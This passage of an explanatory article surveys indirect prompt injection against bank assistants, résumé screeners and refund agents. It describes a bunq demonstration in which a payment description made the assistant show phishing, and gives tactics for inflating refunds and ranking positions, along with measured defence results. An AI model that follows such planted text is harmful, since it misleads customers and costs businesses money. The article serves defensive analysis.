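1. The attacker sent the target €0.02, with text meant for the assistant in the description.
2. The customer opened the app and asked to see recent transactions.
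3. The assistant fetched the transactions, including the attacker's.
4. The model followed the planted text, and the assistant showed the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank asking them to confirm their identity again.

The message appeared in the bank's own app, so the customer had no unfamiliar sender to be suspicious of. It could also mention the customer's real transactions.

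| Control | What it allowed | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant boundary | Access to this customer's account only | Read this customer's transactions, one of which was the attacker's payment |
| Read permission | Reading transactions and their descriptions | Read them because the customer asked |
| Action permission | Answering the customer in the app | Answered the customer |

All three controls held. A bank's customers are mostly individuals, but the boundary between them works like the one between tenants. When Bunq launched its chatbot Finn in 2023, users could ask only about their own finances, according to Tweakers' *Bunq introduceert AI-chatbot Finn voor beantwoorden vragen over financiën*. The demonstration involved no other customer's data, and the assistant didn't move any money.

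bunq already had guardrails against prompt injection. Vissers and Van hamme write that such filters easily catch a crude attack, but this text blended in with ordinary transaction data and became dangerous only when the model read it in context.

This was a controlled demonstration, and the account comes from Blue41, which worked for the bank and sells monitoring for AI agents. bunq appears not to have published its own account. Blue41 removed the bank's name from a later version of the article. Both versions say that Blue41 and the bank confirmed the fixes worked, and neither mentions a real victim.

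Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a related flaw at another, unnamed bank. The bank's assistant displayed text from invoices and payment references as part of the web page, so code hidden in the text could run with the customer's login. The evidence for the payment route is weaker because the testers repeated some of the planted instructions in the customer's own request. When they reported the flaw, the bank first replied that it was "scoped only to your user" and so no danger to other customers. The bank was relying on the boundary between customers and overlooked that anyone who sends a payment can put text in it. It fixed the flaw within two days of the report.

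### When a person acts on the answer

In bunq's survey of Irish users, 66 percent trusted AI tools from their bank more than general chatbots. That trust makes a manipulated answer from the bank's assistant more dangerous than a phishing email, which many people have learned to doubt.

The same thing could happen at the kitchen shop. Suppose the stranger's ticket makes the agent tell an employee that a manager has already agreed to a $400 refund. The employee issues it using their own permission, and the log shows a normal staff refund. Requiring human approval doesn't help if the person approving relies on the agent's false answer.

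It is also unclear who would bear the loss. In March, Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, refused compensation to a bunq customer who had moved her balance to a savings account at the suggestion of the bank's chatbot. She had wanted to stop a dubious company from taking money by direct debit. According to Security.NL's *Kifid*, the account's withdrawal limit then kept her from part of her money for two months, and she claimed more than €8,000. Kifid held that she, not the bank or its chatbot, had decided to move the money, and it found no proof that the advice was wrong.

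Nobody had tampered with that chatbot, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays when an outsider causes a false answer. But a bank could make the same argument about a customer who acted on such an answer.

### Rankings that an applicant can change

Businesses also use models to rank sales leads and job applicants. The agent is allowed to put the list in any order, so no ranking will fail a permission check.

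*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one added sentence could move an applicant in a ranking. Two models ranked pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job. The added sentence either praised the applicant or told the model to rank that applicant above the others, and it never added a qualification. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, half had ten years and half had five.

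| Average places gained by one applicant | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal applicants, praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal applicants, command | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Less experienced applicant in the mixed pool, praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced applicant in the mixed pool, command | 6.5 | 2.6 |

If DeepSeek normally ranked the five less experienced applicants last, their average place was 8. A gain of 6.5 places would move one of them to about 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. When the applicants were equal, praise worked as well on DeepSeek as a command, so a defence that looks only for commands would miss an equally effective attack.

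The advantage disappeared once about 80 percent of equally qualified applicants used the trick, because they were competing for the same places. The trick is still rare in practice. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1 percent. In more than 90 percent of those, the hidden text listed skills, experience or similar material and contained no instruction. Some dated from 2019, before companies commonly used language models for screening, and were probably aimed at keyword searches. This is better evidence of real use than exists for the data thefts, though the study didn't measure whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

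More reasoning seems to help models resist prompt injection. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested résumés containing commands, hidden keywords, invented jobs or false changes to the job requirements, all meant to raise the applicant's rating. The attacks succeeded about 95 percent of the time against GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, but 17 to 26 percent with high reasoning, depending on where in the résumé the text was. GPT-5 Mini is now more than a year old, and current models probably do better.

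Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers reduces the risk further but doesn't remove it. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested a model called Jev, which can only choose among permitted actions. Planted text often changed the probabilities of those actions but rarely changed the choice. Jev chose the action the attacker wanted in 1.8 percent of cases, or 3.5 percent after the attacker used the model's scores to adapt the text. Some attacks succeeded where two options had been nearly tied beforehand. A shop that sorts tickets into eight categories should therefore expect most trouble with tickets that could fit more than one category.

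### The right tool with the wrong details

An outsider can also change the details of an action the agent is supposed to take. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent settling a dispute about a damaged item. The marketplace's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives reasons for paying $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to refund this buyer, so if it pays the higher figure, only the amount is wrong.

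Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon built 90 such cases and tried up to six ways to get the same harmful result in each. The buyer could simply demand the larger amount, cite a policy that doesn't exist, claim that the system can't process less, warn of a chargeback, reinterpret the figure on record or state a false total. The table shows average results for five models, the newest roughly a year old.

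| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | Demands | False claims about current facts | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Marks around tool results | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| User's request repeated after each result | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| Removal of suspected injections | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Rules about tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
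| Tracking where values came from (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent's rules blocked few harmful calls because those calls used a tool that the task required. In a closer look at two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of 116. CaMeL blocked nearly all the harmful calls, but it also prevented most of the legitimate work.

These results explain why many benchmarks overstate protection. In AgentDojo, for example, the attacker usually gives the agent a new task. A defence can stop that by refusing any tool the user's task doesn't need, which the benchmark counts as a success. The same defence doesn't prevent a refund that is $175 too large. A test that used only demands would also have measured a 2.4 percent attack success rate after suspected injections were removed, although false claims about current facts succeeded five times as often.

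The bunq attack would look harmless in a benchmark that counted only forbidden actions, because the assistant took none. To detect this kind of harm, a test has to compare the agent's answers with and without the outsider's text, which is the comparison behind noninterference. Baxi and colleagues did this with résumés, as did Mu and colleagues.

A permitted action can also reach the wrong person. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, summarises work by Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti. Many customer-service chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire made some of them send other people what amounted to phishing emails from the company's own address. The chatbots were allowed to send transcripts, but the software didn't properly verify who was asking.

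An attacker can also cause harm by getting a permitted action done too early. The kitchen shop might refund returned goods only after the warehouse receives them. If a customer writes in a ticket that the parcel is already back and the agent believes it, the shop refunds an item the customer may never return. Conflux wouldn't stop this if customers were allowed to trigger refunds for returns, because Conflux lets attackers use authority they already have.

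### False statements and injected instructions

The customer who lies about a return gives the agent no instructions. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues distinguish misinformation from prompt injection by asking who has authority over the decision. Text is an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its writer has no authority to settle, even if it contains no command. A lie about something the writer is entitled to report is misinformation. In their refund example, the buyer has no authority over the authorised amount, so text meant to change it is an injection. But if the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer is the right source, and a false answer is misinformation.

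| Text in the shop's records | Who can settle the matter | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tells the agent to refund an order | The shop | Injected instruction |
| A customer writes that shop policy adds $20 to every refund | The shop | Injection by this definition, although it contains no command |
| A customer falsely reports that a bowl arrived cracked | The customer, at least at first | False statement |
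| An employee enters the wrong delivery date by mistake | The employee | False record without an attack |

Researchers use different criteria for what counts as injection. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) treats invented but visible claims in a résumé as a problem of truthfulness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues count hidden lists of skills as injection because the applicant concealed them from human readers, even though some of the skills may well be real.

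A model that never followed an instruction from an unauthorised person would still read that the bowl arrived cracked and conclude that the shop owed the customer a refund. An honest employee reading the same ticket would probably do the same. Perfect instruction integrity would prevent the harm in the first row of the table, and in the second if the model also knew that only the shop sets its policy, but not in the other two. A model that disregarded every claim from a customer would be safe from these lies, but it couldn't answer complaints.

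### Labels, quotations and second sources

The simplest remedy is to give the model less to read. Blue41 recommends leaving out transaction descriptions unless the user's question requires them. Ordinary code can add up a month's grocery spending without showing a language model what each sender wrote.

When the text does matter, the app can show it as a quotation, such as in a box labelled "message from the sender of this payment". It can also show a source beside each claim in an answer, so an employee can see that the manager's supposed approval comes from a stranger's ticket. As with records of authorship, ordinary software has to add these labels, not the model. Neither Blue41 nor Positive Security tested whether customers notice such labels or become more careful. Positive Security confirmed a narrower fix at the second bank, which now displays the assistant's output as plain text.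 Code in the output no longer runs, but a customer could still read and believe a lie in it.

Another defense is to mark outsiders' text for the model, but its test results are weak. Barach reports that marking stopped every attack on a set of 104 résumés, but the screener was a simulation programmed to ignore instructions inside the marks. With real models, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues found that marking lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0 to 15.6 percent. Mu and colleagues instead told the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. In their main comparison, this lowered the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points but raised the rate of wrongful rejections by 12.5 points, which leaves honest applicants worse off.

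Restricting links would make a phishing message like the one in the bunq case less useful. Blue41 discussed this and several other measures with the bank but doesn't say which ones bunq adopted, so the successful retest can't show how much link restrictions contributed. Link restrictions wouldn't stop a message that asked the customer to phone a number or transfer money to a "safe" account.

Checking important facts against a second source has better support. For résumés, the second source can be an image of the page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave a model this image and the text a computer extracts from the page, then asked it what a human reader wouldn't see. About 93 percent of the résumés this method flagged contained deliberately hidden text. Two existing injection detectors, which read only the extracted text, found 7 and 5 of 100 résumés with hidden text. A third found 87, but it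 flagged well over 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés in the test. The comparison, which hireEZ now uses in its product, can't catch a lie that the applicant leaves visible.

For refunds, the second source is the shop's own database. In about 99 percent of the cases where two of the models tested by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues explicitly rejected a planted claim, they cited the record the user had named. This suggests that it helps to tell an agent which record settles a question, but every request in the benchmark did so and 17 percent of attacks still succeeded. It is safer for ordinary code to take the amount from the order record, as in the refund example for CXI. Such a rule can block a lot of work if it covers every important value, as CaMeL's low completion rate shows, but a shop could start with refund amounts and payment details, which it already has on file.

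Some claims can't be checked against a second source. If a customer writes that a bowl arrived cracked, the courier's data will show only that the parcel was delivered. Shops had this problem long before they used AI, and they usually handle it by asking for the item back or limiting what they refund without proof.
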